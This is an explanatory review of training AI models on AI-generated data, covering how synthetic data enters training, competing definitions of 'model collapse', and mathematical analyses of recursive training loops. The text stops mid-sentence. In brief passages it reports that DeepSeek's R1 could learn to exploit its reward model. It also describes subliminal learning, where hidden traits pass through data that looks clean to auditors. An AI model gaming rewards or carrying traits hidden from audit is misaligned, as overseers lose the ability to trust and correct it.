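# Training AI models on AI outputs: degradation, drift and whether people can still audit them

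## How AI outputs become training data

Developers increasingly train AI models on text, images and reasoning produced by other AI models, usually called synthetic data. Some of it enters by accident, when developers collect web pages that turn out to be AI-written. Developers use much of the rest deliberately, because good human text is finite and models can produce material the web rarely contains, such as long worked reasoning. Since 2023, researchers have studied the concern that models trained on one another's outputs will get worse, mostly under the name "model collapse".

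### What a model learns, and in what order

A generative model learns the pattern of its training data and produces new examples like it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, put this formally: the data come from some unknown distribution, and training fits a second distribution that should lie as close to it as possible. A distribution here is the full range of possible examples, with how likely each one is. For a language model the examples are texts, and the model handles them one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole text is a product:

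p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that real texts score higher under this formula. The model writes by drawing the next token from its own probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Researchers often measure the fit by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that each token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely ones.

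The tail of a distribution consists of its rare examples, such as unusual facts, minority dialects and odd styles. These are easily lost in copying. A fact that appears in one text out of 10,000 will be missing from a sample of 1,000 texts about nine times in ten, and when it is missing, a model trained only on that sample cannot learn it.

Current models are trained in several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, lists them in a typical order: pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts, then fine-tuning on examples, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, without example answers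 from the developer. The attempts are scored, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the version used for reasoning models as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each question and adjusting the parameters to make the correct ones more likely.

### Four routes into the training set

AI outputs enter these stages by four routes, and it matters a good deal whether a route includes a verifier. A verifier is anything that checks outputs before they enter training, such as a test, a proof checker, a person or another model.

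AI outputs can enter training data by accident when developers scrape web pages that contain them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the base model behind its reasoning system R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using ordinary web pages and e-books and adding no synthetic data on purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some of the pages nevertheless contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. Scraping does not itself include a check for accuracy, and the filters developers apply to crawled pages mostly judge quality and rarely test whether an answer is true. The amount of AI output collected this way grows as AI-written text spreads online.

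Other developers generate a corpus deliberately. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text that the data company DatologyAI produced for the Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing web pages. The company selected good source documents, then had models turn them into question-and-answer pairs, give them a more instructive tone or pack the information more densely. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a smaller corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that uses no ordinary web text and was generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Every question and answer in it meant for memorising facts starts from a real passage. Its makers designed a fifth of the question rows to receive a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model that sees only confident answers learns always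 to answer. Starting from a real passage limits error but does not guarantee that each answer is right. Only parts of SYNTH have a firmer check. For arithmetic, the pipeline changes the numbers in a template and recomputes the solution.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Reuters reported a small case in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* (The Straits Times, November 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. On a much larger scale, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent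 accounts. It adds that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions. Distillation does not itself check the teacher's answers, so unless the developer selects or scores them first, as the Shanghai group did in choosing its 5,000, the student is also trained on the teacher's errors.

Finally, a model can train on its own rewarded attempts. When a mechanical check decides the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, directly from the base model without any fine-tuning first. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with a chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) and a final answer. A rule compared the final answer with the known one, or a compiler ran the program against test cases. A second reward covered format. Each attempt's score was its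 reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and only the reward for correctness counts, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, the scores are equal and the question contributes nothing to training. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

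So the model wrote all the reasoning it learned from, and it improved enormously. It could improve because the answer key and the compiler supplied new information at each step by marking its answers right or wrong. This distinguishes the process from a closed loop, in which successive generations receive no new information from outside. However, verifiers vary in strength. For open-ended requests, which no rule can grade, DeepSeek used a reward model, a neural network trained to score answers. It used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that with longer use R1 may learn to exploit the reward model.

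These routes also overlap. SYNTH is a generated corpus, but the models that wrote its questions and reasoning were trained on a larger model's outputs, so training on SYNTH is indirect distillation from that larger model. DeepSeek attributes part of R1-Zero's ability to reasoning text already in the pretraining data, which let the base model produce plausible attempts for the reward to score.

### Knowledge, language and auditing

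People who worry about training models on AI outputs tend to use "getting worse" for three different problems. A model may lose knowledge of the world. Its language and knowledge may move away from what people understand. Or it may become harder to audit, meaning that people who examine its data, reasoning or behaviour can no longer find out what it does and why.

R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its chains of thought became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. This is language drift, in which a model's language moves away from ordinary human usage during training. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so nothing kept the reasoning in one language. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to the target language, performance fell slightly.

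Language models retrained on model outputs can lose knowledge and still write fluently. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training corpora, starts from this problem. A reader who judges the text by its style would miss the factual errors.

Models can become harder to audit even without degradation or drift. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait, such as a preference for owls, from data that has no visible connection with the trait, so someone who reads the data finds nothing wrong. Xie and Hu point out that this need not lower performance. Unusual language, on the other hand, does not always prevent auditing. The reasoning in SYNTH consists largely of arrows, circles and other marks that stand for logical steps and degrees of certainty, but a person can learn to read it because its makers chose the notation and explain it.

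### What "model collapse" means

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gives the best-known definition of model collapse, calling it "a degenerative process affecting generations of learned generative models". A generation is one round in which a model trains and then produces data for the next. Each generation's outputs pollute the training set of its successor, which then misrepresents reality. In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the original data distribution. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that has little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety.

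Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each new generation on the previous one's output. They gave each generation the opening of a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The model was weak to begin with, and generation 0 had already placed a single church in both the 18th and the late 19th century. The early stage of degradation is more troubling in practice, because a model can lose information about rare events while it still handles common cases well. Shumailov and colleagues add that rare events often concern marginalised groups, so the loss affects those groups more.

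Model collapse differs from two older problems in that it can happen without a new task or an attacker. In catastrophic forgetting, a model that learns new tasks one after another loses its skill at earlier ones. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

Researchers in this field have used the term "model collapse" for quite different measurements. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications by hand for a position paper subtitled *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, and found eight definitions, many of them never stated outright. Several rest on population risk, a model's average error over the whole distribution of real data. This average can stay steady while errors on rare cases grow, so whether a model counts as collapsed can depend on the measure used.

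Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) repeatedly retrained an image generator, StyleGAN2, on pictures of faces while adding its outputs to the training data. By the fifth round, the distance between its images and real ones had doubled, and then it levelled off. They called this collapse because the model had become worse than one trained on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) looked at the same graph and concluded that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing. Both read the graph correctly but defined collapse differently, the first as any increase in error and the second as an increase without limit.

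Schaeffer and colleagues set out a cleaner case with linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relation to data. A researcher fits a line to real measurements, uses it plus random noise to produce new outcomes for the same inputs, and fits again. Each round can either add the new data to the earlier data (accumulating) or keep only the newest batch (replacing). When data accumulate, the test error rises towards a ceiling of about 1.64 (π²/6) times that of the first fit, but when data are replaced, it grows without limit. The table gives Schaeffer and colleagues' verdict on both runs under each definition.

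| What counts as collapse | Accumulating | Replacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Average error on real data rises catastrophically | No | Yes |
| 2. Average error rises at all, compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Average error grows without limit over generations | No | Yes |
| 4. Variety shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| 5. The scaling law changes (the relation between amount of data and performance) | Yes | Yes |
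| 6. Whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | No | No |
| 7. The tails of the real data disappear | No | No |
| 8. The model produces examples that the real data could not contain | No | No |

The accumulating run has collapsed under two definitions and the replacing run under four. The seventh definition corresponds to early collapse as Shumailov and colleagues define it, and under it even the run whose error grows without limit has not collapsed. The first definition uses the word "catastrophic", usually without a stated threshold.

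Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers do not delete the internet after each model, so results that depend on replacement are of little use for predicting the future of large models. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They do expect some loss of tails and of whole clusters of real data, but do not know how much or how fast, and they leave open how scaling laws will change. This seems a fair reading of a scattered literature, but it relies on their judgement of how to weigh the evidence, and Schaeffer also co-authored the Gerstgrasser paper, which is part of the dispute they are assessing. The forecast concerns pretraining on web-scale data and applies less to distillation or to models that learn from their own rewarded attempts.

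Later papers have drawn on the list of definitions without agreeing on one. *Context Collapse* (2026) restates all eight in an appendix. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) acknowledges that usage varies and adopts its own test, which counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. A developer who has run out of human text might add an equal amount of synthetic text and get a better model, but that model could still count as collapsed if doubling the human text would have improved it significantly more.

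## Mathematical models of a closed training loop

In a closed loop, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Large language models are too complicated for anyone to prove much about such a loop directly. Theorists therefore study much simpler models, sometimes just a table of frequencies or a bell curve, for which they can calculate what each generation loses.

Shumailov and colleagues trace the loss to three sources of error. The main one is finite sampling. Any finite sample can miss part of the distribution it comes from, and this error disappears only as the sample grows towards infinity. The second is limited expressiveness, which means that the type of model cannot represent the data however many examples it has. For instance, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks puts much of its probability in the gap between them. On its own, this error would do damage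 only once, because the next bell curve could copy the first exactly. The third is imperfect learning, which means that the training procedure or its objective may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

These errors usually compound over generations. A more flexible model does not necessarily help, because it may closely fit the noise in its training sample and reproduce it in its outputs as part of the pattern.

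### How a rare fact disappears

The simplest model is a table of frequencies. It records how often each item appeared in the training sample and then produces items at random with those frequencies. It can represent any distribution over the items and matches the sample exactly, so any error comes from sampling.

Suppose that a fact has probability q and that the next training set consists of M independent draws. Each draw misses the fact with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability

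(1 − q)^M.

A fact with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each draw has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws. Once the fact is missing, its entry in the table is zero, so the model never produces it and no later generation can recover it. A bigger sample would make this fact less likely to go missing, but there are always rarer ones. About 37% of the facts that a sample should contain once on average go missing, whether the sample has a thousand draws or a trillion.

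A fact that survives the first generation can still be lost, because the next generation starts from however many copies remain. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that a fact appearing λ times in the original data has a chance of about 1 − exp(−λg) of surviving k generations, where g is 1 for the first generation and then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. For a large corpus, their formula gives the following values.

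| Appearances in the original data | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

A fact that appears ten times as often therefore lasts roughly ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues also ran the loop on n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, starting from Wikipedia text and producing a million tokens per generation. The share of distinct items that survived stayed close to the calculated share, even though the theory strictly covers only single-word frequencies.

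The table of frequencies gives a lost fact a probability of exactly zero, which exaggerates the loss. A neural network can still give some probability to text absent from its training data. But it does this by generalizing from similar cases, so it may just as easily produce something false. Shumailov and colleagues count probability given to things outside the original distribution as an error in its own right.

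If the loop runs for long enough, the table loses everything except one item. The proof treats the loop as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one, with the current table as the state. If every draw in a sample is the same item, the next model and all later ones can produce only that item. From any other table, the loop has some chance, however small, of eventually reaching this state, and given enough time it will. Shumailov and colleagues extend the argument to models in general because computers store parameters with limited precision, so a model has only finitely many possible states. This extension requires that the model can represent a distribution with a single possible output.

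The probability that a fact eventually fills the whole sample equals its starting share, q. A fact's expected share of the next sample equals its current share, so its average share over many runs of the loop stays at q. Since each run ends with a share of either 0 or 1, the fact must take over the sample in a fraction q of the runs and disappear in the remaining 1 − q. Shumailov and colleagues give this 1 − q as the probability of losing information. It applies to an endless loop, but is easy to mistake for the risk in one generation. For the one-in-a-thousand fact, it is 99.9%, compared with a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation of 1,000 draws.

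The model can take a very long time to reach its final state. Variety can be measured as the chance that two draws from the model differ. On average, this chance is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation, where M is the number of draws per generation. With 1,000 draws, it takes about 690 generations to halve. Rare items begin to vanish from the first generation, while several common ones can persist for hundreds, which is why early collapse affects the tails and late collapse affects the whole distribution.

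### Why a bell curve narrows and wanders

Now let the data be numbers and the model a Gaussian, the bell curve described by a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). Each generation draws n numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these for the next curve. With the standard unbiased estimate of variance, which is correct on average, one generation looks like this:

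next mean = current mean + random error with variance (current variance ÷ n)

next variance = current variance × random factor with average 1

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, although nothing in the second line seems to make it shrink. This holds whatever the distribution of the original data, provided the data vary at all.

This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. With 101 samples, that factor typically differs from 1 by about 14%. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or about 98% of the original variance. The typical run therefore loses about 1% of its variance per generation, so the variance halves in roughly 69 generations and falls to about a thousandth of its original value in 690.

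The average variance over many runs nevertheless stays exactly at its starting value. Variance can grow without limit but cannot fall below zero, so a few runs with very large variance offset the many that have almost none. After 690 generations, about nine in ten runs have lost more than 90% of their variance, and only about 3% have more than they started with.

This matters for definitions of collapse based on average error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyses a version in which the mean is known and only the variance needs estimating. After T generations, the average squared error of the estimated variance is (1 + 2/n)^T − 1 times the square of the true variance, which grows without limit as T increases. Meanwhile, the probability that the variance has fallen below any given threshold above zero approaches 1. Someone who saw only the average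 error might think the models were becoming far more diverse, when almost all of them were losing diversity. A developer runs only one sequence of models, so the typical run seems a better guide than the average.

The mean follows a random walk. With 101 samples, its first step is typically about a tenth of a standard deviation, and later generations can't correct the error because they have no access to the true mean. If the spread stayed fixed, as in one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the expected squared error of the mean would grow by 1/n of the variance per generation, where n is the number of samples. After 100 generations of 100 samples, the mean would typically be one standard deviation from its true value. When the loop also re-estimates the variance, the steps shrink as the distribution narrows, and each run ends with a narrow spike around an arbitrary value.

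How soon collapse happens depends on the sample size, n. Suresh and colleagues bound the probability that a given amount of spread remains, and the time their bound allows for collapse grows in proportion to n. With a million samples per generation, the typical variance would take about 690,000 generations to halve. They conclude that forgetting is slow in these simple models if the estimates are close to the best possible. Xu and colleagues show that bias speeds up collapse, because errors then accumulate in one direction instead of partly cancelling. It is far from clear that a neural network trained on its predecessor's text comes close to the ideal case.

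### Errors that add up and data that stop helping

In linear regression, when each generation's data replaces the last, the test error grows in direct proportion to the number of generations. Elvis Dohmatob and co-workers proved this result, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) builds on it. The first fit differs from the true relation by a random error. The second is fitted to data generated from the first, so it carries over that error and adds a random error of its own. Because these errors are independent, their expected squares add up. In the simplest case, with d uncorrelated inputs and T data points, each generation adds an error of d/(T − d − 1) times the variance of the noise in the data. With 10 inputs and 111 data points, that is a tenth of the noise variance, so after ten generations the accumulated error equals the noise variance.

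Producing more synthetic data in each generation slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues find that the error grows like the logarithm of the number of generations if the second generation trains on twice as much purely synthetic data as the first, the third on three times as much, and so on. After 100 generations, the error would be roughly 5 times that of the first fit, compared with 100 times under plain replacement and at most about 1.64 times when data accumulate.

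*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers the problem for a developer who relies on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more data. Its basic model is a learner that memorises answers and fails on any question it has not seen in training. Some questions are much more common than others, with the probability of the i-th most common proportional to 1/i^β for some β above 1. With T real examples, the error falls in proportion to T^−(1 − 1/β). For β = 1.5 this is one over the cube root of T, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

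Synthetic data often lack the rare questions. One cause is deliberate. Developers commonly make a model choose only among its likelier next tokens, or lower the "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards the likely ones, since this tends to produce cleaner text. But the tail also shrinks without any such setting, because a generator that has itself seen only T₀ examples has met only about the T₀^(1/β) most common questions. If the synthetic data stop at rank k, the error becomes, up to constant factors,

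T^−(1 − 1/β) + k^−(β − 1).

The second term does not contain T, so more synthetic data cannot reduce it. With β = 1.5 and a cut at the 1,000th question, the questions beyond that rank make up about 2.4% of real ones, and the learner will fail on all of them. Improvement levels off at around 32,000 synthetic examples (k^β), and a million more would hardly help. If the generator thins out its tail instead of cutting it off, the error keeps falling, but more slowly than with real data.

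Before that plateau, a developer with few real examples gets a better model by adding synthetic ones, because they cover common questions that the small real sample missed. Even a small share π of real data eventually ends the plateau, after about k^β/π examples. With 2% real data in the example above, this is about 1.6 million examples. From then on the error falls at its old rate, as if only the real examples counted. A developer can also buy rare examples, but these must begin close to where the synthetic data stop. Examples from much deeper in the tail leave a gap, and the plateau remains.

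This clean recovery applies to tasks with a single right answer. For ordinary text, a mixture of real and synthetic data always differs somewhat from real data, which keeps the error from falling below a certain level. Dohmatob and colleagues nevertheless saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama2-7B on Wikipedia text. The model received the first 96 tokens of each passage and wrote the next 32, which became training data for the next model. The first synthetic dataset was still useful up to a point, the second much less so, and mixing in 2% of the original text removed much of the damage. They also trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Rare divisors disappeared from the synthetic data, and models trained on that data never learned to find them.

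Over many generations, Dohmatob and colleagues add the tail's contribution once per generation, so the error again grows linearly. This step is informal and looks too pessimistic for simple resampling, since a loop can lose each rare question only once. By Suresh and colleagues' survival formula, ten generations with β = 1.5 would multiply this part of the error by about 1.8, whereas linear growth would multiply it by ten. The plateau after a single generation is the firmer result and probably more relevant to a developer who trains on the output of one existing model.

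### Image generators and variable selection

Two analyses from 2026 extend the theory to diffusion models, which many image generators use. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been added to data in increasing amounts. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Both analyses assume that each generation trains on a share α of fresh real data and that the rest is output from the previous generation. The loop is therefore never fully closed, though most of the training data is synthetic when α is small.

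*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that fresh data gradually reduce the effect of old errors in the loop. An error made m generations ago has a weight of (1 − α)^(2m), where α is the share of fresh data. With 10% fresh data, an error from ten generations back has about 12% of its original weight, while with 50% it has about a millionth. But each generation also adds new errors, and if it always adds at least some minimum amount, the models never settle back on the true distribution. The result applies when each generation's error is small, and the number of examples needed for that may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data.

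*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), also by Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, removes learning error and sampling error and finds that the loop still drifts. Developers stop removing noise slightly early because the calculation becomes unstable near the end. Each output therefore keeps a trace of noise, which the next model learns as part of the data before adding its own. If a share α of each round's training data is fresh, the loop approaches a fixed limit in which a share α of the distribution has received the noise once, α(1 − α) twice, α(1 − α)² three times and so on. As α approaches zero, that limit approaches pure noise.

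Repeated training erodes the fine structure of the data distribution most. The analysis splits the distribution into components, from coarse ones such as its overall spread to fine ones such as tails and separate clusters, and assigns finer components a higher degree. With 10% fresh data and an early stop at time 0.01 on the paper's noising time scale, the formula leaves 91% of a component of degree 2 over repeated rounds, but only 13% of one of degree 100. A single round leaves 99% and 61%. In this idealised setting, stopping later with each generation, so that the leftover noise tends to zero, removes the accumulated damage.

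Khelifa and colleagues tested this over eight generations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The models approached the predicted limit, and did so faster with more fresh data. But the images also lost fine detail, which leftover noise cannot explain because noise adds fine-grained variation. They attribute the loss to errors in the learned model. Early stopping therefore does cause drift, but imperfect learning may cause more of the visible damage in practice.

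Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study damage that happens before anyone fits the final model. In fields such as genetics, researchers may have thousands of possible predictors and few observations. They often begin by ranking the predictors by how strongly each is related to the outcome, and keep only the highest-ranked. If successive models supply the outcomes, this ranking gradually comes to reflect the models' errors.

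In one linear model, each generation learns from r examples with p variables, where r is smaller than p. When the variables are uncorrelated, the expected signal is multiplied by r/p in each generation. With half as many examples as variables, less than a thousandth of the signal remains after ten generations. If the generated outcomes contain no noise, variable selection eventually becomes no better than chance. If three variables out of 1,000 matter and the researcher keeps 50, the chance of keeping all three is then about 1 in 8,500. Correlations between variables can make selection worse by ranking irrelevant variables above relevant ones, and a larger sample will only reinforce the wrong ranking.

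Zhang and Chen tested three ranking methods on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. As the loop continued, all three chose variables that overlapped less with those chosen from real outcomes. Predictions became worse even when the final model trained on real outcomes, because it could no longer use the variables the ranking had discarded. Keeping half of the real outcomes, or keeping all earlier data, generally reduced the damage, though the benefit varied by method. Real outcomes that arrive after the selection cannot bring back a discarded variable unless the researcher repeats the selection, so this loss is harder to repair than the others. In *A Tale of Tails*, for example, real data added late can repair the model.

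### What the theory leaves out

The most dramatic results concern endless loops, but real loops are short. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mostly assumes infinitely many generations, while their experiments cover only a few. They add that whether a model collapses completely depends on the problem, but that it can move noticeably away from the original within a few generations. The calculations above support both points. A table of frequencies with a million samples would take hundreds of thousands of generations to lose most of its variety, but it loses over a third of the facts expected to appear once in the sample in the first generation.

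Most of these models also leave out fresh data. Shumailov and colleagues define a general loop that mixes original data, the previous generation's data and new output, but their main theorems set the share of original data to zero. Suresh and colleagues leave mixtures of human and synthetic data to future work. In the diffusion analyses, which do include fresh data, the drift has a limit that depends on how much fresh data each generation receives.

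None of the mathematical models described here includes a verifier. Each successor trains on a random sample of its predecessor's output, right or wrong, whereas developers filter their synthetic data and sometimes check every answer. The proofs that loss is inevitable do not apply to training with an answer key, such as R1-Zero's. Filtering alone guarantees much less. It can remove false statements, but it cannot restore a fact that the model never produces, and a filter that prefers typical, well-written text will remove more of the rare material in the tail, much as cautious sampling settings do in *A Tale of Tails*.

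## Mathematical conditions that prevent collapse

Accumulating data keeps the error of repeated linear regression below the ceiling mentioned earlier, about 1.64 times that of the first fit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this by calculating the expected test error after n generations:

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²).

Here d is the number of uncorrelated inputs, T is the number of data points each generation adds, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The sum in brackets starts at 1 and never exceeds π²/6, which gives the ceiling.

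The terms shrink because each new batch joins a larger pool. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit a tenth as far as it would alone and adds a hundredth as much to the squared error. Under replacement, the new batch is the whole training set, so every generation adds the full amount. If the batches are purely synthetic but grow in proportion to n, all of the data carries new noise, and the larger sample reduces the added error only to 1/n of the original amount. The total is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which gives the logarithmic growth described earlier.

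With 10 inputs and 111 data points per generation, the formulas give these errors, in multiples of σ²:

| Generations | Replacing | Replacing with growing batches | Accumulating | As much real data as the accumulated pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |
| Endless | No limit | No limit | 0.164 | 0 |

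Accumulating data limits the damage, but the model's error stays above that of the first fit. After ten generations the pool holds 1,110 data points. The same number of real measurements would have given an error about 17 times smaller.

A loop that discards its earlier data can also keep its error bounded if the batches grow fast enough. If generation n trains on n² times as much data as the first, it again adds regression error proportional to 1/n², so the ceiling on the total is about the same as for accumulation. But the hundredth generation would need 10,000 times the original amount of data. Bias makes the requirement stricter. Xu and colleagues give an example in which each estimate is off by the inverse square root of its sample size, always in the same direction. Samples that grow like n^1.5 would be enough without that bias, but with it the estimate drifts away unless they grow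 faster than n².

### Mixing in fresh real data

Developers usually collect new human data for each model as well, though they can't always tell it apart from AI output. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this situation for a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Each round adds samples from both the true distribution and the current model to a pool. The next model's mean and covariance (the spread in every direction) are calculated from the whole pool, treating all samples alike.

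They found that the estimate converges to the true distribution if and only if each round's share of fresh real data in the whole pool, added up over all rounds, gives an infinite sum. This is because each round, on average, multiplies the existing error in the mean by 1 minus that round's share. If the sum is finite, the product of these factors converges to a number above zero, so part of the early error remains permanently.

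When every batch has the same size, the batch added in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool. The outcome then depends on how the real fraction of each batch changes:

| Real fraction of the batch in round t | Fresh real share of the pool | Sum over all rounds | Recovers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | About constant/t | Infinite | Yes |
| 1/log t | About 1/(t log t) | Infinite | Yes |
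| 1/√t | About 1/t^1.5 | Finite | No |
| 1/t | About 1/t² | Finite | No |

The fraction of real data in each batch can shrink toward zero without ruining the estimate, provided it shrinks slowly enough. But even an unlimited supply of real data is not always enough. If the fraction in round t falls like 1/√t and each batch has ten samples, a million rounds bring in about 20,000 real samples, and the total keeps growing without limit. Someone who could pick out the real samples would get ever closer to the truth by using them alone, but in a pool of ten million they are too diluted for that.

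For a process that fails this test, collapse means that the error persists but stays bounded, much as in regression with accumulating data. Even if no real data arrive after the first batch, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

A training process can also pass the test but converge too slowly to be useful if more than half of each batch is synthetic. Below half, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, which is the same rate as for purely real data, though the error is larger. Above half, it falls only in proportion to 1/N^(2r), where r is the real fraction of each batch. Halving the error then takes 4 times as much data if 75% of each batch is synthetic, 32 times as much at 90%, and about 10^15 times as much at 99%. Turgeman and Tirer proved this only for the mean, but the covariance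 followed the same pattern in their simulations.

Those simulations began with 20 real samples and added ten samples per round. At 90% synthetic data, the error rose by 25% before it started to fall. By the time the pool held a million samples, about 100,000 of them real, it was about as informative as 100 real samples. Detecting and removing the synthetic samples would therefore have made the pool about 1,000 times as informative.

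Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its images became better than the first model's whenever each batch included some real photographs, but they eventually stopped improving when a large share of the batch was synthetic. The theory does not predict this plateau, which Turgeman and Tirer suggest may be due to their simple training method and small model.

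### One outside data point

A result published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 seems to require even less. In *Lost in Retraining*, an earlier version of that paper, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, which are distributions that a fixed list of averages determines completely. A biased coin is a simple case, because its share of heads describes it fully. They fit each model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Language-model pretraining usually has the same objective.

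In a closed loop, the coin eventually lands only on heads or only on tails, and a table of frequencies ends with a single item. More generally, each average in the list drifts until every data point in a batch has the same value for the quantity being averaged. Models with more parameters lose variety faster. Adding one outside data point to every generation can keep the model from getting permanently stuck like this, however many synthetic points accompany it.

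"Prevents" has a narrow meaning here. The parameters don't converge to the truth but keep moving, and over time they settle into a stable pattern of variation. For large batches, Jangjoo and colleagues derive the long-run probability of finding the parameters at θ as proportional to

exp(−2m × D(θ)),

where m is the number of outside points per generation and D(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model at θ fits the true distribution.

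If a coin's true probability of heads is q, this formula gives an estimate that is right on average and has variance q(1 − q)/(2m + 1). If the coin is fair and each generation includes one real flip, every estimate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in the long run. The loop has not collapsed, but a model from a randomly chosen generation might give heads a probability of 5% or 95%. With 100 real flips per generation, the estimate is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points. Using more synthetic flips makes the estimate change more slowly between generations but doesn't reduce its long-run spread.

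The problem is worse for rare facts. A fact with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing would turn up in the single outside point about once every thousand generations. With batches of 1,000, the loop usually loses it again within a few generations, so most models in the sequence would lack it.

This result differs from Turgeman and Tirer's because its loop discards earlier data. They also allow a tiny constant share of real data, but they keep every sample, so random errors average out and the estimate converges. When earlier data is discarded, each generation adds as much new noise as the last.

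Jangjoo and colleagues found that regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameters, can also prevent freezing. It worked in a simple model of interacting magnets. But with an exponential penalty on the mean of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, the loop still ended with a model that always predicts zero. Outside data prevented this. Even where a penalty works, it pulls the model towards its designer's assumptions, which may be wrong.

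Accounts for the public make the result sound stronger than it is. In King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, Roudi describes it as one data point stopping models from generating gibberish, but the theorem concerns loss of variety in much simpler models. Foffano is more careful in *Lost in Retraining*, an article for the research centre in Trieste where Marsili works, and notes that these models differ from realistic neural networks. The paper says that large networks have far more parameters than the classical statistics behind the theorem assumes.

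### When the original data stay but the model still collapses

The results so far depend on convenient distributions. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum likelihood in general. Their loop starts with n real samples, and each generation adds n synthetic ones to the pool. No real data are added later, so after T generations the real share is about 1/T.

They prove that the model nevertheless stays close to the truth if the family of models is smooth enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the fitted and true parameters is at most

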